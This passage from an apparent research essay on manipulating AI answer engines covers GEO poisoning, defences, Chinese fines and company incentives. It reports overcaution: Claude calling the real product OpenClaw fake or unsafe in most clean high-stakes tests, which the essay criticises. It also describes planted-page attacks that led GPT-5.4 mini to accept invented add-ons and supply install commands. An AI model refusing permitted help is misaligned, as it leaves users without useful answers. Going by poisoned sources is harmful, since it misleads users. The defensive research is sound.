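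OpenClaw raised the success rate of forged authority from 27.3% to 59.1% with Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it with the other two models. The researchers didn't find out which part of OpenClaw caused these effects. A company therefore has to test the combination of model and software that its customers will use, and test it again when either changes.

A second model might catch some of the remaining errors. For the consumer technology questions, the researchers asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers without telling them about the attack, then had GPT-5.4 mini rate the same answers. When an attack succeeded, the models gave their answers an average of 0.61 out of 1, while GPT-5.4 mini gave them 0.30. When the attack failed, the two ratings differed by only 0.05. A company could have its model search again when the gap is large. This might work less well if one company trained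 both models, because they could share weaknesses.

### Warning the user

If doubt remains, the system can pass the evidence on with a warning. GDI doesn't object to a chatbot using a sanctioned site as long as the answer names the source and gives the context. In GDI's audit, Claude questioned or contradicted a false claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, while Mistral did so in 20%. The two models repeated false claims about equally often, so counting repetitions would have missed this difference.

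A useful warning must be specific. "Consult a professional" fits every medical answer, and SearchGEO rightly gave no credit for it. A user deciding whether to buy GlucoBalance Pro would learn much more from a note that only three websites mention it and that all three appeared this month. Such a note would also be fair to a genuine new product, because it describes the evidence without accusing anyone of fraud.

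It is still unclear how much warnings help. These studies scored the text of the answers and didn't measure whether people noticed the warnings or changed their minds.

### When to give no answer

The system can also decline to recommend anything. Suppose that a good recommendation is worth $1 to the user and a bad one costs $10, as might happen with a useless medicine. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is good, giving it is worthwhile only when:

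*p* × $1 > (1 − *p*) × $10

This requires *p* to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. A system that counted the three signals from the opening example separately would put the chance at 99% and recommend the product. A system that recognized them as one purchase would put it at 83% and decline. Double counting therefore does the most harm when a mistake would be serious, because that is when the system most needs an accurate probability.

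But declining too often is also a problem, and SearchGEO's main test didn't measure it. The attackers promoted only invented products, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would have got a perfect score.

In a smaller test for this problem, Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten situations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as booking travel automatically. Without any attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten cases, although OpenClaw is real. It gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly.

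The results reversed when the researchers planted three pages recommending an invented add-on. Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted every fake and supplied the command to install it. In a related test with add-ons for three AI systems, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of 18 fakes and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

Claude made no false rejections in 11 clean questions about another AI assistant and ordinary developer tools, so it doesn't seem to reject genuine products in general. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the add-on would only read information, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw as fake or unsafe, but still gave no useful answer in three of them. It's reasonable for Claude to be more careful when the stakes are higher, but not to call a real product fake, because saying "I couldn't confirm this" would have protected the user just as well without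 harming the product's maker.

### Fines and standards in China

Some governments are also trying to make manipulation less profitable. China has moved quickly since its state broadcaster's Apollo-9 test in March. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from GALA, an international alliance of advertising lawyers, explains that authorities mostly regard deceptive GEO as already illegal under laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights.

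Regulators have begun to use those laws. The market regulator in Shenzhen fined a small GEO company 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) for false advertising, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The company had probed AI models to learn what they tended to cite, invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. In June, a Beijing district had fined another GEO company the same amount. That company had made up figures about itself, including a 49% market share.

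Fines of this size won't deter a successful agency. An agency with 200 clients who each paid 3,600 yuan for one quarter would take in 720,000 yuan, so the fine would be about 7% of its sales for that quarter. If the chance of a fine were one in ten, the expected penalty would be less than 1% of those sales.

The legal reasoning is also unsettled. The Beijing regulator said the invented figures had interfered with the normal operation of AI search products. 陈兵 and 朱家熠 (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that an AI system's use of false information isn't necessarily interference in the legal sense. They think false advertising is easier to prove, because a regulator doesn't have to show that an AI system cited the claim or that a customer believed it.

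The scholars would leave honest GEO alone, even if a company publishes the same accurate facts many times. A harder case is a company that publishes so many true but one-sided statements that the AI system's overall conclusion is misleading. The scholars would base an AI company's liability on what it could control, whether it was at fault and what harm resulted. It shouldn't be liable for every false page its system cites, but it couldn't escape liability by calling its technology neutral.

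Their most practical suggestion is that clients, agencies and platforms keep records of what they published, where and when. Investigators could then trace apparently independent articles to one order. The scholars also want regulators to repeat questions over time, instead of running a single test, to check whether a false claim keeps returning after the original page has gone.

China also has voluntary standards for GEO that cover measurement, contracts, pricing and manipulation, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026). They may help clients avoid dishonest agencies, but an agency that sells deception can ignore them.

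China's larger campaign against AI misuse is harder to assess. Xinhua reports that authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts. It lists false information, impersonation and violent or vulgar material among the targets but doesn't mention GEO, so these numbers don't measure how well China is dealing with manipulated AI answers.

### Do answer engines have enough reason to act?

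An answer engine may have less reason to police the web than a search engine funded by advertising. Google sells advertisements beside its results, so it loses money if spam drives people away. Google can also threaten to cut off a site's visitors, but a publisher of content made for machines has few visitors to lose. If an answer engine only ignores a weak page, that doesn't stop the publisher from trying again.

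寻空 argues the opposite, that companies have a reason to remove paid articles if they want to keep their users. Somebody who asks a chatbot to choose a robot vacuum cleaner wants reliable advice without advertisements. If the chatbot bases its recommendation on paid articles, the user saves half an hour but buys the wrong machine. DeepSeek's decision to advertise its filtering supports this view.

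Advertising doesn't always encourage a search company to keep the web clean, either. Fourteen of the news sites connected to TigerWeb carried the same Google AdSense code, and Google takes a share of the revenue from such ads. The distinction between search companies and AI companies is also less clear now that Google provides both ordinary search results and AI answers.

The claim is most convincing when users can't discover the mistake. Someone who buys a bad vacuum cleaner on a chatbot's advice will notice within a week and may blame the chatbot. Someone who gets a false answer about the village of Volnoye will probably never find out, so the company loses nothing. Competition for users should therefore improve shopping advice sooner than answers about obscure political events, and outside audits matter more for the political answers.

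Cost is another reason for a company to limit its checks. If a careful check costs one cent and a subscriber who pays $20 a month asks 300 questions in that time, checking every answer would cost $3 of the $20. Checking only the 5% of answers that depend on a few new or closely connected sources would cost 15 cents.
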